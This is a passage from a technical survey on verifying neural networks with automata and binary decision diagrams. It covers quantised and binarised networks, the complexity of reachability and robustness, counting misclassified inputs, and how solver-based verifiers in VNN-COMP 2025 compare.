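A longer string needs a larger network, so no single network recognises the whole language. For a fixed length T, a network can recognise the strings of any language, regular or not, because there are only finitely many of them. For example, the language of n letters a followed by n letters b is not regular, but it contains at most one string of length T. A single ReLU node can recognise that string by counting the positions with the correct symbol, subtracting T − 1 and applying ReLU.

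Dhayalkar argues that no fixed network recognises this language at all lengths, because doing so would need unbounded memory. But a fixed network has a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot read strings of unlimited length from a regular language either. We get a real connection to regular languages if we reuse the same block for every symbol and allow only finitely many states, which gives a recurrent network unrolled for T steps.

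Dhayalkar also states that the transitions of a finite automaton are linearly separable, which is false for the even-parity automaton in the experiments. Let A₀ and A₁ be the weights a linear threshold gives to the two states, and B₀ and B₁ the weights for the two symbols. To detect the odd state, A₀ + B₁ and A₁ + B₀ would both have to exceed the threshold, while A₀ + B₀ and A₁ + B₁ stayed below it. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two. The formal lemma only requires a two-layer ReLU network, and such a network exists.

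In the main experiment, Dhayalkar trained networks of this shape on 2,000 random strings for the even-parity automaton. Mean accuracy over five random seeds was 100% for lengths 1 to 7, then fell to 99.75%, 99.42% and 98.17% for lengths 8, 9 and 10. These figures measure how well training finds suitable weights. The theorem does not depend on them, because we can write down exact weights for any length.

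Feedforward networks recognise far less than finite automata do when a string is encoded as the binary digits of a single real number. For a ReLU network with one input and rational weights, the inputs between 0 and 1 that give a non-negative output form a finite union of intervals and single points, all with rational endpoints. Büchi automata can recognise any such union, but they can also recognise the set of numbers with a 0 in every second binary place. This set is infinite but contains no interval, so no ReLU network of this kind can recognise it.

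## Finite-word automata and decision diagrams for quantised and binarised networks

Engineers often quantise a network to run it on a small device, replacing its floating-point numbers with numbers of only a few bits. In a binarised network, the extreme case, all weights and activations are +1 or −1. A proof about the original network doesn't apply to the quantised one. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that quantisation can destroy properties of the original network.

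Quantised networks are easier to describe with automata in that their inputs have finitely many digits, so ordinary finite automata can replace Büchi automata. For binarised networks, the automaton becomes a binary decision diagram, a graph that reads input bits in a fixed order and ends in true or false.

### Automata that stop after the last digit

Suppose every number has exactly k digits after the point, with k = 0 for integers. A word now has a last column, and the automaton accepts if the run ends in an accepting state. Union, intersection, projection and the closure step for leading zeros work as before. The subset construction is enough to take a complement, so we don't need breakpoints or weak automata.

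Dual endings also disappear, but for y = c·x with a positive integer c, this removes only the two outermost of the c + 2 live remainders, leaving c. The automaton accepts if the final remainder is 0. It can also read finite words from the last digit to the first. It then stores a carry between 0 and c − 1, which also has c possible values.

Finite words also let us describe the rounding in a device. Let the weights of a node be W₁/2^j, …, Wₙ/2^j with integers Wᵢ, and let Xᵢ and Y be the stored inputs and output, measured in units of their last digit. Leaving out the bias, the remainder after the last column is

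D = W₁·X₁ + … + Wₙ·Xₙ − 2^j·Y.

The choice of accepting remainders determines which relation the automaton checks:

| Relation between inputs and output | Accepting remainders |
|---|---|
| The output equals the weighted sum exactly | D = 0 |
| The device rounds the weighted sum down to k digits | 0 ≤ D < 2^j |
| Inputs and output are real numbers cut off after k digits | −P < D < N, and always D = 0 |

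Here P is the sum of the positive Wᵢ, and N is 2^j plus the absolute values of the negative Wᵢ. For example, with weight 3/4 and input 5, the exact product is 3.75. A device that rounds down to an integer returns 3, so D = 3·5 − 4·3 = 3, which the second row allows.

### Cutting off digits safely

The last row of the table covers networks that compute with real numbers, when we use finite words only to simplify the automata. Cutting off digits while keeping the exact automaton can remove correct input-output pairs. For example, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10 in binary. If we keep one digit after the point, this becomes 0.0 + 0.0 = 0.1, which the exact automaton rejects. If the only violation of a property depended on this sum, we would wrongly conclude from the emptiness check that the property holds.

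A sound abstraction has to accept the shortened form of every correct word. It may also accept other words, since they can only cause false alarms. In addition, shortening reduces each summand and the sum by less than one unit of the last digit kept. Measured in these units, X₁ + X₂ − Y is therefore a whole number greater than −2 and less than 1, so it is −1 or 0. In the example, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The abstraction only has to accept words in which X₁ + X₂ equals Y or is one unit smaller.

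These two values correspond to the two states of the carry automaton. In the revised version of their paper, Sälzer and colleagues suggest letting each automaton accept where it would otherwise read the point. For the carry automaton, this gives the right tolerance for sums truncated to integers. The first version instead mentions rounding to the nearest integer, which needs a different tolerance. Rounding turns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 into 0 + 0 = 1. Each of the three numbers can be off by up to half a unit in either direction, so X₁ + X₂ − Y can be −1, 0 or 1.

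The automata for the property must also account for truncation. Cutting off digits preserves a ≤ b, but it can turn a < b into an equality. For example, 0.25 and 0.3 both become 0.0 when we keep one binary digit after the point. If a violation requires a < b, the abstraction must therefore also allow a = b.

If we add a tolerance at every node, the errors can accumulate. Suppose two hidden nodes both compute x₁ + x₂ and the output node subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. In the abstraction, each hidden value can independently be X₁ + X₂ or one unit more, and the subtraction adds its own tolerance, so the automaton accepts outputs from −2 to 1 units. Each further digit reduces this error by halving the size of a unit. We could avoid the error by building the infinite-word automaton for the whole network and stopping it after k digits, but that is the large automaton we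 wanted to avoid building.

### A prototype for integer networks

The first version of the paper, from 2022, describes a Python prototype that turns networks into finite-word automata. Sälzer and colleagues call these networks binarised, but only the weights and biases are restricted to +1 or −1. The inputs and hidden values are integers of any size. The networks map integers to integers, so the automata are exact on integer inputs and need no tolerance. They don't cover the real inputs in between, where a property that holds for every integer can fail. For example, |2x − 1| is at least 1 for every integer x but 0 at x = 1/2.

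The program follows the construction for infinite words, with a few improvements. Each automaton reads only the tracks it needs. Since the order of the summands doesn't matter, the addition automaton stores each label as the output digit and the number of 1s among the summands. For ten summands, this replaces 2,048 columns with 22 labels. The program builds the automata for multiplication directly instead of through repeated addition.

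The program also reduces each automaton immediately after any step that may have produced unnecessary states. Finding the smallest nondeterministic automaton is PSPACE-hard, so it instead merges bisimilar states, which can match each other's transitions step by step. This takes polynomial time but does not always give the smallest automaton.

The test networks were tiny, with one input, one output, one to five layers of two nodes, and random weights and biases. Without the reductions, the running time and the numbers of states and transitions grew exponentially with the number of layers. In a second test, on five networks with four layers, the reductions removed from 80% to just over 90% of the states.

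This is a large saving, but no reduction can stop the exponential growth in general. If all weights and biases are +1, the slope for positive inputs doubles with every layer, and a network with L hidden layers of two nodes computes

y = 2^L·x + 2^(L+1) − 1.

Different remainders need different continuations, as with multiplication by a constant, so even the smallest automaton has at least 2^L states. The revised 2023 version leaves out the prototype and mentions finite words only as future work.

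### One neuron as a counter

In the binarised networks of Zhang and colleagues, the activations are +1 or −1 too, so each hidden value is a single bit. A neuron with n inputs computes a weighted sum, adds a bias b, and outputs +1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Let A be the number of inputs that equal their weights. Each of these adds 1 to the sum and each of the others subtracts 1, so the sum is A − (n − A) = 2A − n. The neuron outputs +1 exactly if

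A ≥ (n − b)/2.

The neuron therefore only has to count the inputs that match their weights. A batch normalisation step before the output usually shifts and rescales the sum with real-valued parameters. This changes the threshold for the count A, but A is an integer, so we can round the threshold up to an integer k. If the rescaling factor is negative, the neuron counts the inputs that differ from their weights instead.

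For example, let a neuron have the weights +1, +1 and −1 and no bias. It outputs +1 if A ≥ 1.5, so at least two inputs must equal their weights. The decision diagram reads the inputs in order and stores the count:

| Node | Input equals its weight | Input differs from its weight |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, count 0 | x₂, count 1 | x₂, count 0 |
| x₂, count 1 | true | x₃, count 1 |
| x₂, count 0 | x₃, count 1 | false |
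| x₃, count 1 | true | false |

On the input (+1, −1, −1), the count is 1 after x₁ and stays at 1 after x₂. The third input equals its weight, so the count rises to 2 and the diagram ends in true. A path ends early if the remaining inputs can't change the result, for example after two matches.

For n inputs and a threshold k between 1 and n, the decision diagram has k·(n − k + 1) nodes. With 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, it has 154,056 nodes. The diagram is a finite automaton for words of fixed length, with a separate copy of each state for each position.

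For neurons with other weights, the diagram has to store a weighted sum instead of a count. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) studies neurons whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1 but whose weights are real numbers. In one example, the weights are 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and the bias is −0.52. This neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the conditions x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 hold, so it has the same diagram as the binarised neuron above.

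For a neuron with n inputs and integer weights, the number of nodes in the decision diagram is at most proportional to n·W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This bound is similar to the number of remainders for a weighted sum. For arbitrary real weights, the general bound is proportional to 2^(n/2), and finding the diagram is NP-hard. One can multiply the weights by a constant and truncate them to integers, but the diagram then describes a slightly different neuron.

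Shi and colleagues tested how precise a neuron's weights need to be. They trained single neurons with 256 inputs to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using ten random seeds. The average accuracy was about 97.8% with one decimal digit per weight and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) also builds diagrams for neurons with real weights, using boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers into one.

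### Why layers are harder than neurons

A diagram for a whole layer has to store the counts of all its neurons at once. The width of a diagram at a given position is the number of nodes there. As with automata, the width of a combined diagram can be as large as the product of the separate widths.

Suppose two neurons each have 100 inputs and a threshold of 50. The weights of the first are all +1, and those of the second alternate between +1 and −1. After 50 inputs, each neuron's count of inputs that match their weights can be anything from 0 to 50. Both counts depend on the same inputs, so only some of the 51² = 2,601 pairs of counts can occur. Among the first 50 inputs, let p be the number of +1s where the two neurons' weights agree and q the number where they differ. The counts are then p + q and p + 25 − q. Since p and q each range from 0 to 25, there are 26² = 676 possible pairs. A diagram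 that determines both outputs needs a separate node for each pair, because any difference in a count can still affect an output.

With ten neurons, the product is 51¹⁰, which is more than the 2⁵⁰ ways to choose the first 50 inputs, so the bound is useless. In the worst case, the diagram may be little smaller than a list of all inputs.

Zhang and colleagues build a network's diagram in much the same way as Sälzer and colleagues build its automaton. They translate each neuron into a counter, join the counters of each layer, and compose the layers. They remove the hidden bits by existential quantification, the same operation that deletes tracks in the automaton construction. This gives one diagram per class, which accepts the inputs that the network assigns to that class.

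For networks trained on reduced images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, they report these sizes when the diagrams cover all possible inputs:

| Inputs, hidden layers and classes | Diagram nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 20 : 10 | 288 | about 0 s |
| 16 : 32 : 10 | 18,864 | 0.78 s |
| 16 : 64 : 32 : 10 | 17,636 | 28.21 s |
| 36 : 15 : 10 : 10 | 152,830,875 | 10,924.51 s |
| 64 : 10 : 10 | not finished | more than 8 hours |

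The networks with 16 inputs have only 65,536 possible input combinations, so we could run them on every one. With 36 inputs there are about 69 billion combinations, and the diagram is much smaller than a list of them, but building it took three hours. None of these networks is a good classifier, and the one with 36 inputs recognises only 27.12% of the test images.

Larger networks become manageable if we consider only inputs near a reference image. The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of positions where they differ. A counter can check whether an input is within distance r of the reference image, so the region of such inputs also has a small diagram. For each layer after the first, the program considers only the combinations of hidden bits that inputs in the region can produce.

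The tests ran eight networks on ten images, giving 80 cases at each distance. The program finished all 80 at each distance up to 4, 75 at distance 5 and 48 at distance 6. At distance 4, a network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons took 6.6 seconds on average. One with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons took 1,428.6 seconds, although its region contains nearly 4,000 times fewer input vectors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably affects running time most, which fits the way layer widths multiply.

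The size of a diagram also depends on the order in which it reads its bits, and finding the best order is NP-hard. The columns of our automata correspond to an order that suits arithmetic. To compare two 16-bit numbers for equality, a diagram that alternates between them needs 48 nodes, three for each pair of bits. A diagram that reads the whole first number before the second needs 65,536 nodes at that point alone, one for each possible value of the first number. The order would matter for networks with several bits per activation, but in 2021, according to Zhang and colleagues, decision-diagram methods could handle only binarised networks.

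### Learning a diagram from queries

Composing layers can produce large intermediate diagrams even if the final one is small. Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi avoided these large diagrams in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning* (2019). Their method adapts Dana Angluin's technique for learning an automaton by asking questions about its language.

The learner starts with a small diagram as its hypothesis. It runs the network to check whether a particular input gets the class in question, and uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true, to check whether the hypothesis is correct on the whole region. The solver needs the network as a formula, and *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had shown how to construct one. If the solver finds an input that the network and the hypothesis classify differently,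 the learner uses it to add nodes to the diagram. If no such input exists, the diagram is exact on the region and the learner stops.

The number of solver calls and network runs depends on the size of the final diagram. Zhang and colleagues put it at n calls and 6n² + n·log m runs for a diagram with n nodes and m inputs, so a diagram with 1,000 nodes requires 1,000 calls and about six million runs. They report that the method took 403 seconds to encode a network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, within a Hamming distance of 6. At the same distance, their own program encoded a larger network, with 64 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs, in about three seconds, more than a hundred times faster.

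According to Sälzer and colleagues, Xu and colleagues' 2021 method also uses active learning, but its automata only approximate a classifier. Such an automaton can show roughly how the classifier behaves, but it can't prove robustness, because it may classify an input correctly that the network gets wrong. An emptiness check would then miss a real violation. The solver in Shih and colleagues' method rules out this error.

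### Counting misclassified inputs

An emptiness check shows whether a region contains a misclassified input. A decision diagram also lets us count these inputs. We work backwards from the ends of the diagram and calculate, for each node, the proportion of remaining inputs that lead to true. A node's proportion is the average of the proportions for the two nodes it leads to.

In the three-input example, the proportion is 1/2 at the node for x₃. At x₂ with count 1, it is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, and at x₂ with count 0, it is (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4. The proportion for the whole diagram is (3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2, so four of the eight inputs produce +1. The calculation takes time linear in the size of the diagram. A nondeterministic automaton would have to be made deterministic first, because it can accept the same word in several runs and we would count the word once for each run.

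To count only inputs near a reference, we first intersect the diagram with the one for the region. Let the reference be (+1, +1, +1), for which the neuron outputs +1. Four inputs, including the reference, are within a Hamming distance of 1. Changing x₁ or x₂ alone changes the output, so two of the four are misclassified.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to the network with 784 inputs, which classifies 88.23% of the test images correctly. Of the 307,721 inputs within distance 2 of an image, the network misclassifies an average of 28,736, or 9.34%. This average is not typical of any of the ten images, because all of the errors come from two of them, a 1 and a 5. The network misclassifies inputs near the 1 only as 2 and inputs near the 5 only as 3, and it gets the 5 wrong even without changes. The other eight images have no misclassified inputs within distance 6.

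Errors can be easy to reach even when the network misclassifies only a small proportion of the inputs in a region. Suppose changing one particular pixel always changes the class, and changing the others has no effect. Within distance 2, only 784 of the 307,721 inputs are misclassified, or about 0.25%, yet a single change is enough to cause an error. The proportion depends mostly on inputs at the maximum distance, because almost all inputs in the region are there. It is better to count the misclassified inputs at each distance separately, which we can do with the same diagrams.

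The main comparison was with NPAQ, a program that estimates these counts from a Boolean formula. Its estimates are designed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability. NPAQ finished 115 of the 120 cases within the time limit, while the diagrams gave exact counts for all 120 and were 5 to 1,340 times faster. Of NPAQ's 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the factor of 1.8. Zhang and colleagues present this as a failure to reach 80%, but the shortfall is only three cases, which could easily be chance.

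One of the reported averages also seems to be wrong. For the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the average proportion of misclassified inputs rises from 25.73% at distance 3 to 97.08% at distance 4. But in a separate test, the same network misclassified at most 3% of the inputs within distance 4 for four of the ten images, so the average at distance 4 should be below 70%.

### Average robustness

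Counting also lets us measure the robustness of a whole classifier. Shi and colleagues define the robustness of an input as the smallest number of bits we must flip to change its class, and average this over all possible inputs. For each class, they start with the set of all inputs in that class and remove every input that a single bit flip can take out of the set. The removed inputs have robustness 1. Repeating this step on the remaining set gives the inputs with robustness 2, and so on.

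Six of the eight inputs to the three-input neuron have robustness 1. The other two, which match the weights in every position or in none, have robustness 2. The average is (6·1 + 2·2)/8 = 1.25.

Shi and colleagues trained two convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random seeds to distinguish handwritten ones from twos in 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images. After training, they replaced the smooth activations with step functions so that each hidden value was 0 or 1, then compiled the networks into sentential decision diagrams, which generalise ordinary decision diagrams and can be exponentially smaller.

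| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Diagram nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The networks have similar accuracy, but Network 1 is much more robust by this measure. Almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like random noise, so the averages over all images are weak evidence of robustness on handwritten digits. On the test images, Network 1 is still more robust, but by a smaller margin.

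Diagrams can also show what a network relies on. Another network of this design, which distinguishes zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy, has a diagram with 5,900 nodes. For one image of a zero, Shi and colleagues found a sufficient reason of three white pixels. They could therefore make the other 253 pixels look like a one without changing the network's classification.

### From counting to volume

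For real inputs, the number of violations is usually infinite, but we can calculate the proportion of a region that they fill. If a deterministic weak automaton recognises the violations, we can treat the digits as random and find the probability of acceptance from each state. As in a decision diagram, each state's probability is the average of the probabilities at the next states. Because the automaton has cycles, we solve a system of linear equations instead of working backwards from the end.

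Take the earlier classifier with y₁ = x and y₂ = ReLU(4x − 2), where x now lies between 0 and 1. Apart from x = 0, which has probability 0, the violations are the inputs with x ≥ 2/3, so the automaton compares x with the digits 0.101010…. Let p be the probability that x ≥ 2/3 when the next digit of 2/3 is 1 and all digits so far agree, and let q be the same probability when the next digit is 0. In the first case, a 0 makes x too small and a 1 leads to the second case. In the second case, a 1 makes x large enough and a 0 leads back to the first. This gives

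p = q/2 and q = 1/2 + p/2.

The solution is p = 1/3 and q = 2/3. The comparison starts with the digit 1, so the violations fill exactly one third of the interval.

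## Cost and scale compared with solver-based verifiers

Output reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so unless P = NP, every exact verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks. Solvers are often much faster than this worst case. The automaton construction has fewer opportunities to save time, because it describes the network's behaviour on all inputs before we check any of them.

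### A network that encodes a logical formula

Sälzer and Lange's translation of formulas into networks, which Bollig used for his logic, shows that reachability is already NP-hard. It starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Bollig's example is

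(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause whose three values are r₁, r₂ and r₃ again contributes 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃). Adding the contributions of the three clauses gives the output

y = 3 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

On inputs of 0 and 1, y is the number of true clauses, so the formula is satisfiable if some such input gives y = 3. But the inputs can be any real numbers. If every input is 1/2, the three values in each clause add up to 3/2, and every 3SAT formula would seem satisfiable. Linear inequalities on the inputs cannot exclude this point, because if they allow all combinations of 0 and 1, they also allow everything in between. The network therefore uses two more ReLU nodes per variable to compute another output, zᵢ = |xᵢ − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only if xᵢ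 is 0 or 1.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | y | Each zᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 3 | −1/2 |

The output region is the single point where y = 3 and every zᵢ is 0. The network maps the second input to this point, so the formula is satisfiable. For k clauses and m variables, the network has k + 2m ReLU nodes in one hidden layer, and we can construct it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for reachability would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

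### Short proofs and exponential automata

Reachability is in NP because the activity pattern of the ReLU nodes is a short proof of a "yes" answer. The pattern records whether each node is active (its output equals its weighted sum) or inactive (its output is 0). Fixing the pattern reduces the problem to a linear program, which we can solve in polynomial time. Wurm uses the pattern as the proof instead of the input because he would otherwise have to show that some suitable input has a short description.

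Robustness is in coNP, since such a pattern also proves that a violation exists. A small change to the 3SAT network shows that it is also coNP-hard. Let the network have two outputs,

y₁ = k − y + |z₁| + … + |zₘ| and y₂ = 0,

where a second layer of ReLU nodes computes the absolute values. No clause ever contributes more than 1 to y, even if the inputs are not 0 or 1, so y₁ is never negative. It is 0 only at an input of 0s and 1s that makes every clause true. Now take the reference input (1/2, …, 1/2) and the distance m/2, so that the region contains every combination of 0s and 1s. The network is robust for class 1 exactly if the formula is unsatisfiable.

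Although these problems may take exponential time, they need only polynomial memory. A solver can try the activity patterns one at a time, reusing the same memory for each linear program, but the automaton construction has to store exponentially many states.

The difference is clearest for networks with only identity nodes. Bollig and Wurm both note that reachability is then in P, because there are no patterns to guess and a single linear program is enough. Yet every Büchi automaton for the single identity node y = 2^k·x has at least 2^k + 2 states.

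### Other norms, equivalence and minimisation

Wurm distinguishes three kinds of robustness around a reference input: the class stays the same, the output changes by at most δ, or the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. For piecewise linear activations, all three are in coNP under both the 1-norm and the maximum norm. He proves that all three are coNP-complete for ReLU networks under the maximum norm, but leaves open whether the third is also coNP-complete under the 1-norm.

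Other norms make the constraints non-linear, so the argument with linear programs fails. Wurm expects this to move the problems towards a complexity class for polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, which is probably much harder than NP. For the Euclidean norm, however, checking that the predicted class stays the same is still in coNP. If we fix an activity pattern and a competing class, the violating inputs form a polyhedron. Finding its closest point to the reference input is a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time.

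Automata cannot exactly represent a Euclidean region over two or more inputs. If an automaton recognised a disc of radius d, we could build one for its boundary, and so for part of the graph of √(d² − x²). This function is differentiable but not affine, so it is not regular. We would have to enclose the disc in a polygon instead.

Wurm also shows that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is coNP-complete. He proves that it is equally hard to decide whether a set of nodes is unnecessary, meaning that we could make the network smaller by deleting them without changing its function.

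Checking nodes one at a time can miss nodes that could be deleted together. Suppose two hidden nodes both compute ReLU(x) and the output node subtracts one from the other. Deleting either node changes the output, but deleting both leaves it at 0. Even a network without unnecessary nodes may not be the smallest one for its function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) needs both of its hidden nodes, but a single identity node computes the same function.

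Wurm argues that deciding whether a network is the smallest of its equivalents is in Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems of the form "for every choice, is there …?" A network is the smallest if every smaller network differs from it on some input. The procedure in his proof guesses a smaller network, but he does not show that its weights need only polynomially many bits, so the proof has a gap. Whether the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ is also open. Minimising a deterministic weak automaton is fast, but the automaton can already be exponentially larger than the network.

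### The automaton for one realistic layer

In a layer of 100 neurons that reads a 28-by-28 image, each neuron has 784 inputs. If its weights are integers between −127 and 127, their absolute values add up to at most 784 · 127 = 99,568. The coefficient of the output adds 1, so in complement notation the neuron has at most 99,570 remainders after the point.

A single automaton of this size is manageable, but intersecting 100 of them gives up to 99,570¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁵⁰⁰. If the weights are spread evenly across their range, a typical neuron has about 50,000 remainders, and the product still has about 10⁴⁷⁰ combinations.

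Minimisation cannot reduce this to a practical size. Let W be the matrix of weights, ignore the biases, and consider inputs for which all 100 neurons are active. By the same argument as for multiplication by a constant, every list of 100 remainders that can still lead to a correct result needs its own state, even in a nondeterministic automaton. These lists are the integer vectors of the form

g − W·f,

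where the entries of f and g lie between 0 and 1 and represent the unread digits of the inputs and outputs. If we round every entry of −W·f up to an integer, we always get such a list. There are therefore at least as many lists as the volume of the set of all vectors W·f.

This set is a polytope called a zonotope. Its volume is the sum of the absolute values of the determinants for every choice of 100 of the 784 columns of W. If the weights are independent and uniformly distributed from −127 to 127, the average volume is about 10³⁹⁴. The construction has to build the automaton for this layer first, even though later layers may make the function simpler again and the minimal automaton of the whole network could be much smaller.

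The layer has 884 tracks, so there are 2⁸⁸⁴, or about 10²⁶⁶, columns of digits. No program can list them all, so the transitions have to be stored symbolically. This is possible for one neuron because whether a column leads from remainder d to d′ depends only on d′ − 2d, so there are at most 99,570 different labels. A decision diagram that reads the column bit by bit and adds up the weights can represent all these labels together with at most 785 · 99,570, or about 78 million, nodes. This avoids listing the alphabet but does not reduce the number of states.

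By comparison, 100 ReLU nodes have at most 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) activity patterns. Trying every pattern would also be impossible, but there are far fewer patterns than states, and solvers usually need to check only a small fraction of them.

### How solvers avoid the full relation

A solver starts with a particular question and looks only for violations. It can exclude many inputs at once without computing their outputs.

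SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search with linear programming. Each ReLU node becomes a Boolean variable that is true if the node is active. The solver fixes some of these variables and checks whether any input is consistent with them. If none is, it looks for a small set of these choices that already conflict. For example, it may find that node 1 cannot be active while node 2 is inactive. It then adds a clause ruling out that combination, which excludes a quarter of all activation patterns.

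Mixed-integer programming describes the same choice by linear inequalities with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a node has the weighted sum z, and we know that z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Then y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

These inequalities force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. An optimiser can first let a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimal value bounds the true answer.

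Branch-and-bound verifiers mostly work with such bounds. For the same node and any α between 0 and 1,

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

A verifier substitutes these bounds layer by layer to get a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. In the earlier classifier, y₁ = x and y₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), where x lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The weighted sum 2x − 1 lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the upper bound for y₂ is x − 1/4. This gives y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1/4, which proves robustness in one step.

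If the bounds are too loose, the verifier divides the problem. For x between −1 and 1, let

y₁ = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 2) − 1.9 and y₂ = ReLU(x).

The second ReLU node in y₁ is always active, and y₁ − y₂ is always 0.1. But the verifier bounds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately. At x = 0, these bounds allow ReLU(x) to be 1/2, so they only show that y₁ − y₂ ≥ −0.4. If the verifier splits the input range at x = 0, every node is linear in each half, and the bound becomes 0.1 in both. One split is enough here, but in the worst case the number of subproblems doubles with every ReLU node.

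### Networks in the 2025 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on a common set of questions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of benchmarks and rank seven tools. The total time limit for each set is six hours, which allows, for example, 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. These are some of the networks:

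| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image classification with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CORA | Image classification | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,528 |

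The smaller CORA networks take as many inputs as the layer in the estimate above and have about seven times as many parameters. By contrast, Sälzer and colleagues' prototype handled layers of two nodes.

The tools did not necessarily answer every question about a network in the competition, and a network's size is a poor guide to how hard those questions are. For VGGNet16, some questions allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change. Transformers are difficult to verify, so the team that proposed the competition's transformers kept them small by greatly reducing the number of layers and attention heads.

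The winner, α,β-CROWN, took part in all the benchmarks. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tightens them by adjusting slopes such as α, and includes the conditions from each split in the bounds. For some smaller networks, it uses mixed-integer programming. Its developers report that a new method for discarding parts of subproblems more than halved the running time on networks used to prove that a controller is stable. NeuralSAT, which follows the SMT approach, came second, and PyRAT, which combines bounds with branch and bound, came third. This order may have changed at the next VNN-COMP, scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon.

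When a tool reports that a property holds, the strength of the guarantee depends on the tool. α,β-CROWN computes with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, while PyRAT's developers say that its bounds account for rounding errors. SobolBox, which came seventh, samples inputs and can report that a property holds without proving it. Counterexamples are easier to trust because the organisers check them by running the network. An automaton built with exact integers avoids numerical errors. A solver can also use exact fractions, but this takes longer.

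### Where an automaton could be worth building

Sälzer and colleagues call their construction "conceptual rather than practical" and suggest looking for problems where it helps to have the network's entire behaviour in one finite object.

An automaton can be worth building for a small network about which we have many questions. Once we have it, we can answer each new question by intersecting it with an automaton for the question and checking whether the result is empty, while a solver usually starts again. But solvers can be very fast on small networks. If the automaton takes an hour to build and then saves a tenth of a second per question, it saves time overall only if we have more than 36,000 questions. The automata for the questions must also be small. For a network with 20 inputs, the automaton for the box from 1/4 to 3/4 in every coordinate needs about 3.5 billion states.

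Checking equivalence suits automata better. To group 100 small networks by the function they compute, we can build 100 minimal automata and compare their graphs, whereas a solver might need up to 4,950 separate searches, one for each pair of networks.

Automata also make it easy to relate inputs to outputs. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the allowed outputs depend on the input. The competition's specification format cannot express this, so the proposers had to add connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. An automaton already has a track for every input and output, so it can compare them directly.

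Other exact representations offer some of the same advantages. NNV, another tool in the competition, can compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property. For a network with few inputs, we can also list its linear pieces. This list can take far less space than an automaton. For example, the function y = 2^k·x has only one piece.

Automata have a clearer advantage for properties of digits. A mixed-integer solver can handle a fixed number of fractional digits, but it can check whether x is a power of two only if x is bounded. A small automaton can check this for every x.
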